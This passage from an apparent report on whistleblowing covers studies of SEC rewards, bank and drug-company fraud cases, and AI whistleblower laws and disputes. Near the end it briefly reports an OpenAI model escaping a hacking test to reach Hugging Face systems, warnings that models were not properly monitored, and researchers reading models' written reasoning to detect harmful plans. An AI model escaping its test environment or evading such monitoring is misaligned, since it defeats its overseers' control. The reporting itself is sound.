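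A better test would compare reports about accounting with reports about harassment at the same companies, since the SEC pays nothing for harassment reports. If only the accounting reports fell, rewards would be a more likely cause. Researchers would still need the SEC's confidential records to tell whether employees had reported to the SEC instead or the fraud had stopped.

Rewards might also lead people to delay reporting. Scheetz and Wall ran an experiment with office workers and managers in which awareness of the Dodd-Frank programme appeared to make participants more inclined to delay. Participants also seemed confused about whether the $1 million threshold applied to the fraud or to the penalty, even with the text in front of them. Under either reading, an employee can gain by waiting. If a fraud would attract a penalty of $800,000 today and $2 million next year, she earns nothing by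 reporting it now and at least $200,000 by waiting, provided that nobody else reports it first and the SEC does not penalise her for the delay. The experiment measured only stated intentions, but the eight awards that the SEC reduced in 2025 show that some successful whistleblowers do wait too long.

### Accounting fraud after Dodd-Frank

Whether the loss of some internal reports would matter depends partly on how much fraud the programme prevents. This is hard to measure because Dodd-Frank applied to nearly all listed American companies at once, leaving no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used older state laws to construct one.

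By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false-claims laws that paid people for exposing many kinds of fraud against the state. If the state's pension fund owned shares in a company, accounting fraud at that company could count as fraud against the state, so its employees could earn rewards even before the SEC programme began in 2011. Berger and Lee used these companies as the control group and examined how much more other companies changed when Dodd-Frank first exposed them to paid whistleblowing.

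Berger and Lee could not count undiscovered frauds, so they used the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to be manipulating them. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12–22% in the newly exposed companies relative to the control group. In their summary, they combined the midpoint of 17% with another study's estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time. This implies that about 19 in every 1,000 large companies avoided fraud because of the programme (0.17 × 11.2% = 1.9%).

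The weak point is the F-score, which identifies accounts that resemble those of known manipulators. It could fall because executives found less recognisable ways to cheat. Companies that attract state pension funds may also have recovered from the financial crisis differently from others. On the other hand, the control companies also faced some extra risk from Dodd-Frank, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

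Dodd-Frank introduced rewards, anonymity and stronger protection together, so the main result does not separate their effects. The state laws provide some evidence on rewards. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 11.5% after companies became exposed to those laws, and it fell further where whistleblowers stood to earn more, which supports Kohn's argument for large awards.

Berger and Lee think that managers tightened their internal controls to find fraud before a whistleblower reported it. If so, the outside reward made internal detection more valuable to companies, the opposite of what business groups feared. But Berger and Lee did not observe those controls directly. They found no effect on the fees that companies paid their auditors, which might mean that prevention cost little or that companies changed less than the theory implies. They also did not measure drawbacks such as time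 spent on false accusations or damage to trust between colleagues.

Wiedman and Zhu also concluded that the programme discouraged aggressive accounting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). It is reassuring that two studies had similar results, although both measure misconduct indirectly, from published accounts.

### After an accusation

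A company may also behave better after one of its employees complains. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies that had faced whistleblowing allegations with similar companies that had not. The sample covered 317 listed companies and came from retaliation complaints filed with OSHA between 2003 and 2010, according to beSpacific's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. Misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell significantly in the accused companies relative to the others, and the improvement lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation.

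These complaints came before the SEC had paid anyone under the new programme, so the result is evidence that whistleblowing and legal protection can work without large rewards. The result also counts against the idea that most complainants are disgruntled staff with nothing to report. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* notes that the accused companies had been significantly more likely to misreport beforehand.

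That finding also makes the later improvement harder to interpret. Companies with unusually bad accounts tend to improve anyway, as troubled nuclear plants might have done without the NRC. A comparison group removes this problem only if its companies had equally bad accounts. An accusation may also coincide with a new auditor, a lawsuit or a change of chief executive, any of which could improve the accounts.

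### The first leak from a tax haven

Fraud is usually hard to observe, but researchers can observe how profitable investors think it is. Heinrich Kieber, a former computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied customer files and passed them to tax authorities. The news broke on 14 February 2008, when German police raided the offices of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post, over alleged tax evasion. In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2021) studied what happened to other banks that had helped people evade tax.

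The study covered 46 listed Swiss banks that had come under American investigation or later admitted helping American tax evaders. It calculated each bank's daily "abnormal return", which is the return its shares actually earned minus the return they would normally have earned given the movement of the market. The sum of these returns over several days shows how much value the news destroyed. The banks' shares behaved normally in the ten days before the leak. Over the next four days they lost an average of 2.2%, according to an earlier version of the study in Stolper's doctoral thesis.

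| Swiss banks | Abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|
| All 46 linked to tax evasion | −2.2% |
| Investigated by US prosecutors | −6.1% |
| Came forward voluntarily | −1.2% |
| Later paid above-median US penalties | −3.2% |
| Later paid below-median US penalties | −1.4% |

Swiss banks with no known link to tax evasion showed no such fall, so a general shock to Swiss banking is an unlikely explanation. A later scandal over the Swiss bank accounts of Uli Hoeness, the president of Bayern Munich football club, also had no significant effect. It brought bad publicity but no new information about leaks, which suggests that investors in 2008 were reacting to the risk of exposure and not just to the publicity. However, large banks were losing heavily on American mortgages that winter, which may have exaggerated the fall among the banks under investigation.

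Customers reacted too. During the first quarter of 2008, foreign deposits in tax havens fell by more than 10% relative to deposits elsewhere. This result is more important than the one about shareholders' expectations because it shows what people did with their money. But the fall in deposits overstates the gain in honesty if some customers moved their money into shell companies or other assets instead of declaring it.

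The study identified 13 later events, including further leaks and new releases of old data, and found mostly small effects on share prices that could have been due to chance. Johannesen and Stolper argue that bankers and customers learned from the first leak that a technician could expose them, and learned little new from later ones.

Kieber took the data without permission and, according to the Max Planck Society's *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing* (2022), sold it to Germany's intelligence service. That makes him unlike a typical protected employee. The study therefore shows that fear of exposure can deter wrongdoing, but not that a law protecting or paying whistleblowers would create the same fear.

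### Why Britain refused to pay

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission asked regulators to consider American-style rewards for whistleblowers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority studied the American programmes and in 2014 advised against copying them. They found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They argued that rewards would benefit only the few people whose information led to a large fine, and would require a costly legal apparatus. They also feared that rewards would encourage malicious reports, allow defence lawyers to portray witnesses as motivated by money, and damage companies' internal reporting channels.

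The objection about evidence is much weaker now, since Berger and Lee's results suggest that rewards can prevent fraud even when nobody makes a report. The objection about fairness still holds. An employee whose warning stops a fraud before it grows may save investors a lot of money and earn nothing, because there is no large penalty to share.

Britain instead made senior people responsible for internal reporting. From March 2016, large banks and insurers had to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", normally a non-executive director, to oversee the independence and effectiveness of the company's reporting system. By that September, the companies also had to set up channels that could handle anonymous reports, tell staff they could go directly to the regulators, and make clear in settlement agreements that departing workers could still blow the whistle. The champion had to make sure the board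 received a report on whistleblowing at least once a year.

### Barclays looks for the author of a letter

A case at Barclays soon tested the new system. In June 2016 the bank received anonymous letters criticising a senior executive it had recently hired and the role of its chief executive, Jes Staley, in the hiring. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written them. Colleagues told him this was inappropriate, but he tried again the following month. The team sought help from an American law enforcement agency but still failed to identify the author.

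Barclays already had a champion by then, as the rules required. The board learned about the search only in early 2017, after an employee raised concerns about it. In May 2018 the two regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They said he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million that December.

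The regulators had shown that they would punish a chief executive personally, which the American reward programme does not do by itself. But any employee could also see that Staley had kept his job after trying to unmask a whistleblower. The champion did not prevent the search, and a director who meets the board a few times a year is badly placed to notice one. The search came to light only because another employee complained.

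Britain has since become less hostile to rewards, at least for tax. In November 2025 HMRC, the tax authority, introduced a scheme that can pay informants 15–30% of the extra tax collected in cases worth at least £1.5 million. The percentages are similar to the SEC's, but the scheme does not pay for reports of ordinary misconduct in banks.

### The hotline at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, had an ethics hotline throughout a scandal in which its staff opened perhaps two million accounts that customers had not authorised. Branch employees had demanding sales targets, and many met them by inventing sales. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties and said it had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for such conduct.

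Several former employees then said the bank had fired them for trying to stop it. Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, told CNN he had refused to open sham accounts, called the hotline and emailed the human resources department in 2013. Wells Fargo dismissed him eight days after the email, citing lateness. In 2017 OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate a manager in Los Angeles and pay him $5.4 million. He had reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the hotline before losing his job in 2010. OSHA concluded that his reports were at least a contributing factor in his dismissal, though Wells Fargo disputed this.

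A hotline run by the employer can make retaliation easier if its staff pass a caller's name to the managers she is accusing. Staff at Wells Fargo also had little reason to think that calling would help, since the sales targets came from the top of the bank's retail business. The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, knew about the problem by January 2010, when its examiners raised some 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices with a senior executive. The regulator later admitted that it had not followed them up properly.

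A reward might have brought the sham accounts to the attention of a different regulator, the SEC. In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay the SEC $500 million for misleading investors about sales figures inflated by those accounts. An employee whose information had led to that case could have qualified for at least $50 million. But few branch bankers would have guessed that a complaint about sales targets was also a tip about securities fraud, and their employer had told them to use the hotline.

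## Pharmaceuticals: whether exposure changes how a company behaves

Drug companies, like Wells Fargo, often give their sales staff demanding targets. But a drug sales representative who sees fraud may be able to sue her employer on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, which the bank's branch staff could not do. Whistleblowers have brought thousands of these lawsuits, and several drug companies have settled more than one, so the industry is a good place to see what companies do after somebody exposes them.

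### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986. A company that knowingly overcharges the federal government can have to pay three times the loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, explains how a private person can bring the case, in what lawyers call a *qui tam* suit:

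1. The whistleblower hires a lawyer and files the suit under seal, which hides it from the public and the company.
2. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. It has 60 days, but a court can extend the deadline.
3. If the government joins, it takes the lead, and the whistleblower receives 15–25% of the money recovered.
4. If the government declines, she can continue alone for 25–30%.

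The Act suits drug marketing because public insurance programmes pay for so many prescriptions. Doctors may prescribe a drug for a use that regulators have not approved, but companies may not promote it for that use. If a company does promote it and the government pays for prescriptions that its programmes don't cover, those bills can count as false claims. Sales representatives are well placed to notice this promotion because they receive the instructions to carry it out. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* examined 41 complaints about such promotion, and 39 of the 55 whistleblowers behind them were sales representatives.

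Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that was still under appeal, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

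The law's future is uncertain. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held the *qui tam* provisions unconstitutional because nobody had properly appointed the whistleblower to act for the government. An appeals court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026, reasoning that a whistleblower does not hold a continuing government office, according to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*. The appeals court left the lower court to consider two other arguments about the president's powers. Similar challenges are pending in another appeals court, and several Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*.

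The government can also end a suit it chose not to join. In 2020 Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the rules, then contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines. Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued for fraud and retaliation, but the government argued that her fraud claims lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both claims in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026). The Act forbids retaliation against people who try to stop fraud on the government, and the trial court had found that Jackson did not adequately allege that she was trying to stop fraud or that Ventavia knew she was.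 The Act may therefore not protect someone who reports a danger without mentioning fraud.

### What suing does to a career

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 whistleblowers from cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. Of the 22 who had worked for the company they accused, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. Managers dismissed the complaints of 12 employees and told them to follow orders. Only six of the 26 whistleblowers had set out to bring a *qui tam* suit. Others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had sued because family or friends encouraged them.

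The suits took nearly five years on average. Eighteen of the 22 employees said their company had pressured them. Some managers changed a whistleblower's duties so that she could not meet her sales targets, which gave them an excuse to dismiss her. At least eight employees suffered devastating financial losses, and only two still worked in the drug industry. Thirteen of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems. The median payment was $3 million after tax and legal fees, but most whistleblowers thought this was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers.

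Drug & Device Law's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010), a post on a defence lawyers' blog, called the study's sample biased because it included no unsuccessful whistleblowers, prosecutors or drug companies. Leaving out unsuccessful whistleblowers probably made the results look too favourable, since they bore the hardships of whistleblowing without receiving any money. The lack of company witnesses is a stronger reason for doubt, because the study relied on whistleblowers' own accounts of how their employers treated them.

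A larger study found less lasting damage. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, traced up to 1,168 employees who had brought False Claims Act suits in health care and other industries. Of those who had complained internally before suing, 37% said the company had fired them, and only about 20% reported no retaliation. But the 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site went about a year, on average, before their next job. That job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while another 21% became self-employed.

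Dey and colleagues also compared 86 whistleblowers with co-workers of similar age in similar jobs. The whistleblowers were no more likely to divorce or go bankrupt, but their incomes were 7–9% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, for at least ten years. The researchers could not see what anyone earned, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. People whose careers collapsed may also be less likely to keep a professional profile online.

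The study estimated the average reward at about $140,000, by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share. This would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. But most whistleblowers get nothing and a small number get millions, so few receive close to the average. The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because many whistleblowers find decent work again, often in another industry, while a minority suffer severe losses that don't show up in an average.

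The results also bear on the concern that rewards discourage employees from reporting problems internally. After appeals courts made larger rewards possible, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits, and a slightly larger share ended in settlement. The share of whistleblowers who had complained internally first did not fall. Like the SEC's data on award winners, however, the study could not count employees who kept quiet or whose companies fixed the problem.

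### Savings after the lawsuits

Leder-Luis studied four groups of cases about Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, to find out whether these suits stopped the fraud. Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent without the suits from similar kinds of spending, or from hospitals that nobody had sued.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Medicare savings over five years |
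|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Hospitals admitted patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
| Hospitals kept spine patients in for a procedure that didn't require it | $214 million | $281 million |
| Allergan promoted Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |

The savings total $18.9 billion, about ten times the settlements, but more than 90% came from a single hospital billing scheme. The other three groups saved about $1.5 billion, against settlements of about $1 billion. The estimate for the billing scheme also assumes that the payments would have kept growing rapidly. If spending in all four groups had stayed level without the suits, the total savings would have been $5.6 billion. Medicare also tightened the formula that hospitals had exploited, which may account for some of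 the savings.

The suit against Allergan, the only drug company in the table, produced no saving. About two months after Allergan settled, the FDA approved Botox for migraine, so doctors could legitimately bill for much of what the whistleblowers had complained about. But the estimates leave out any fraud that other companies avoided for fear of a similar suit. They are good evidence that exposure can stop a particular scheme, especially in hospitals, but they don't show whether the company became more honest in general.

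### Companies that settled again

Repeated settlements suggest that some drug companies did not change how they behaved after exposure. The table combines cases listed by Kesselheim and colleagues with a later case from Leder-Luis. Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000.

| Company | Year | Settlement | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner-Lambert | 2003 | $49 million | Kickbacks and hidden discounts to private insurers |
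| Warner-Lambert | 2004 | $430 million | Promoting Neurontin for unapproved uses |
| Pfizer | 2009 | $2.3 billion | Illegal marketing to doctors |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 2005 | $150 million | Inflating the prices that government paid |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 2012 | $1.5 billion | Promoting drugs for unapproved uses |

A second settlement does not prove that a company broke the law again after the first, because cases take so long that the second may cover conduct from before the first. The Neurontin whistleblower filed his suit in 1996, seven years before Warner-Lambert's first settlement. Much of the conduct behind GlaxoSmithKline's 2012 settlement took place before 2005. The Pfizer case is harder to excuse, because prosecutors said the company was illegally promoting other drugs while it was negotiating the Neurontin settlement.

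Corporations and Health Watch's *New Study Tracks Pharmaceutical Fraud and Abuse in the United States, 1996-2010* (2011) reports that prosecutors had recovered $12 billion from 31 False Claims Act cases against drug companies since 1996. The study's researchers still thought the whole industry needed to change how it marketed drugs. A company that expects to settle years later may treat the payment as a cost of selling more drugs now, particularly if the managers responsible will have left by then.

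### Sales pay and outside monitors

In 2011 GlaxoSmithKline stopped basing its American sales representatives' bonuses on individual sales targets, which were one of the causes of illegal promotion. It later extended the policy to other countries. This is more convincing evidence of change than a new ethics statement, because a representative who earns nothing extra from an improper prescription has less reason to seek one. But the company was under investigation at the time, and in 2019 it brought back sales-based bonuses for some representatives.

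Its 2012 settlement came with a corporate integrity agreement that required it to keep the new pay policy. Companies sign these agreements, usually for five years, so that the US health department's inspector general will not bar them from public insurance programmes. They typically have to appoint a compliance officer, train staff and hire outside reviewers to check their conduct. This resembles the oversight at the Millstone nuclear plant, except that the overseers there had to stay until the company showed it had improved.

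These agreements depend on enforcement, but the legal office that oversees them spent only $7.1 million on all its work in 2018, according to Leder-Luis. The threat behind them is also weak for a large drug company, because barring it would deprive patients of its medicines. Pfizer was already under one when it settled in 2009, and it then signed another.

### Ranbaxy: falsified evidence about medicines

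Most of these cases concerned prices and marketing, but at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, staff falsified test data. Regulators rely on such data to judge whether a medicine is safe and effective, much as outsiders may have to rely on an AI developer's own safety tests.

In August 2004, Dinesh Thakur's boss at Ranbaxy, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to check whether the company's statements to regulators matched its data, according to The Quint. Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013) reported that Thakur found scientists had substituted cheaper ingredients and manipulated tests. They had also bought brand-name drugs and used them in place of Ranbaxy's own to win FDA approval.

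Late that year Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board, with the chief executive present. His 24 slides described fabricated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries, according to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019). Someone asked the company secretary to leave before Kumar began. The Quint, drawing on a book about the case, reports that the minutes did not survive.

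The internal report had a very favorable start, because a senior executive had ordered the investigation and taken documented evidence to the board within months. The directors had the information and still did not fix the problem, so a better reporting channel would not have helped. Thakur left in 2005 and contacted the FDA that year. He later said that the company's failure to act had left him "with no choice" (Associated Press, *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, 2013).

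Enforcement took years. FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's Dewas plant in 2006 and again in 2008, according to Business Standard. Thakur filed his sealed lawsuit in 2007. In 2008, about three years after he first contacted the agency, the FDA banned imports of 30 drugs from the Paonta Sahib plant, according to domain-b's *Ranbaxy fined $500 mn by US regulator over drug safety lapses* (2013). A 2012 injunction kept drugs from both plants out of the United States, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*.

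In May 2013, more than eight years after Kumar's presentation, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received about $49 million. Fortune reported that prosecutors charged no current or former executives.

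Ranbaxy emphasised that the conduct was several years old and that its current managers had cooperated, according to the law firm Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). But in September 2013 the FDA blocked drugs from a third plant, at Mohali. In January 2014 it blocked a fourth, at Toansa, where inspectors had found staff retesting failed ingredients until they got acceptable results. Sun Pharmaceutical agreed to buy Ranbaxy that April. The FDA allowed Mohali to supply the United States again in 2017, but in 2023 it told Sun to correct further problems there before releasing more drugs to American customers.

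The lawsuit punished Ranbaxy and rewarded Thakur, but the import bans did more to protect patients because they worked even if the company never became honest. The bans protected only Americans, however. Kumar had warned the board about drugs in more than 40 countries, and the bans did not stop Ranbaxy from selling them elsewhere.

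## AI developers: laws, company policies and disputes

Dinesh Thakur could show that Ranbaxy had broken the law, because the company had lied to regulators about its drugs. A researcher who thinks her employer's new AI model is dangerous often cannot show that any law was broken, since few laws set out how safe a model must be. Her protection therefore depends on whether the law covers reports of danger as well as lawbreaking. California and New York protect some reports of danger, and a bill to do so nationally has been before Congress since May 2025.

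### California's threshold of 50 casualties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks.

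LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees in two tiers. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. For example, an employee could tell the state's attorney general that her company is ignoring its published safety plan. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. That definition might cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and the courts may have to decide.

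A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping somebody make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 53 does not protect an engineer who warns of a flaw that might kill 20 hospital patients, unless the flaw also involves a violation of the law. A cyberattack that a criminal orders the model to carry out doesn't count either, however large.

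LawAI worries that this threshold will discourage people from reporting, because the harm from a new technology is hard to estimate. Few employees could say with confidence whether a flaw threatens 40 people or 60.

SB 53 does more to support reports made inside the company. Large developers must run an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell the board each quarter about the reports and the company's responses. These duties address the common fear that a report will be ignored. But an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, while the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her manager learned her name and punished her.

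SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluation firms from retaliation, although AI developers often hire contractors to test models. The fine for retaliating is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of the law. A covered employee can also sue for damages, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. Lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, since damages could be large for AI researchers who stand to lose shares worth millions.

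It is less clear what a report would achieve. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state office that collects incident reports from companies lacks clear powers to make them change anything.

### Broader protection in New York and Europe

New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors, and it protects people who report a danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. According to LawAI, significant harm to a single person can be enough. The engineer who feared for 20 patients would have much better protection in New York than in California. About two-thirds of the 50 leading AI companies are based in California, according to Transformer.

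In October 2026, the New York City Council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Like the SEC's awards, these payments would not help someone who warned of a danger that broke no law.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. In November 2025 the EU launched an online tool for sending such reports securely. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which matters because couples often both work in the AI industry. European workers must still connect the danger they report to a breach of law, but this is easier than in most American states because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

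### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect workers across the United States who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal AI technology. The bill offers no rewards for reporting, but a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

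Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that the danger test is neither new nor especially loose. Federal law has applied it to government employees for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. Koch's group, AIWI, campaigns for such laws, but the comparison with SB 53 holds regardless of who makes it:

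| Law | Whom it protects | Dangers that break no law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; covered employees only | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger, even to one person | In force |
| EU directive | Workers and some relatives | Not covered unless linked to a breach of EU law | In force |
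| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger | Pending |

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident from July 2026. An OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

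*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats about warnings from two OpenAI employees. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the employees told executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The Democrats also complain that OpenAI left the warnings out of an earlier reply to Congress. If the account is right, fear did not keep these employees quiet. The proposed law would have made it safer for them to go to the government next, but it would not have given any official the power to slow the tests.

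Grassley has tried several ways to pass the bill. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but The Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

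The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* will lapse if it does not pass before a new Congress meets in January, and its supporters would have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but that need not hurt the proposal, since the six senators backing it include three from each party.

Congress could also override parts of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bring California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The effect on employees would depend on which whistleblower protections remained in the final text.

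### What the companies publish

OpenAI released its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over agreements that restricted what staff could say. Transformer found the policy general, with few specific guarantees. It also objected that reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a whistleblower sued. OpenAI expanded the policy in 2026. Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, testified at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 that the company had "strong internal policies that protect against retaliation".

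Anthropic was about to publish its own whistleblowing policy in December 2025, according to Transformer, but AIWI still listed it as unpublished in mid-2026. The list may have been out of date. AIWI's list covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, all of which say they have a policy. AIWI credited only OpenAI with publishing its full policy.

None of the six published how many reports it received, what it did about them or how many whistleblowers later left. By contrast, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. SB 53 requires large developers to give their boards regular updates, but the public doesn't see those. Without figures, outsiders cannot tell a trusted channel from one that nobody uses, although the number of reports alone would not be enough, as with Boeing's Speak Up.

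AIWI also surveyed and interviewed people inside AI companies. It reports that a large share did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. One respondent wrote of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken internal whistleblowing training. AIWI doesn't give the number of respondents or say how it chose them, so the survey cannot show how common these worries are. People who already distrust their employer may also be more willing to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers.

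Koch told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After the reports, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. That July, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements also seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred anyone from going to a regulator.

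Kokotajlo also signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024. About half of the signatories stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Its boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. American whistleblower laws seldom protect disclosure to the press, so the signatories asked for more than most legislators have offered.

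Jacob Hilton, another signatory, credited OpenAI for dropping the agreements but said employees might still fear being "fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. OpenAI had fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that April over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

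In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues see this as part of a pattern but acknowledge that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation. An employer may dismiss a whistleblower for real misconduct or for misconduct it has invented or exaggerated, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

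### Three researchers and a leak

The dispute that began in autumn 2026 concerns Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI. Modern AI models write out notes as they work through a problem, and researchers read these notes for signs that a model is planning something harmful. All three wanted AI developers to avoid designs that let models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records.

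The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the most detailed account of what followed:

1. In August, Balesni and others wrote a proposal for companies to keep models' notes readable. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had written a similar proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
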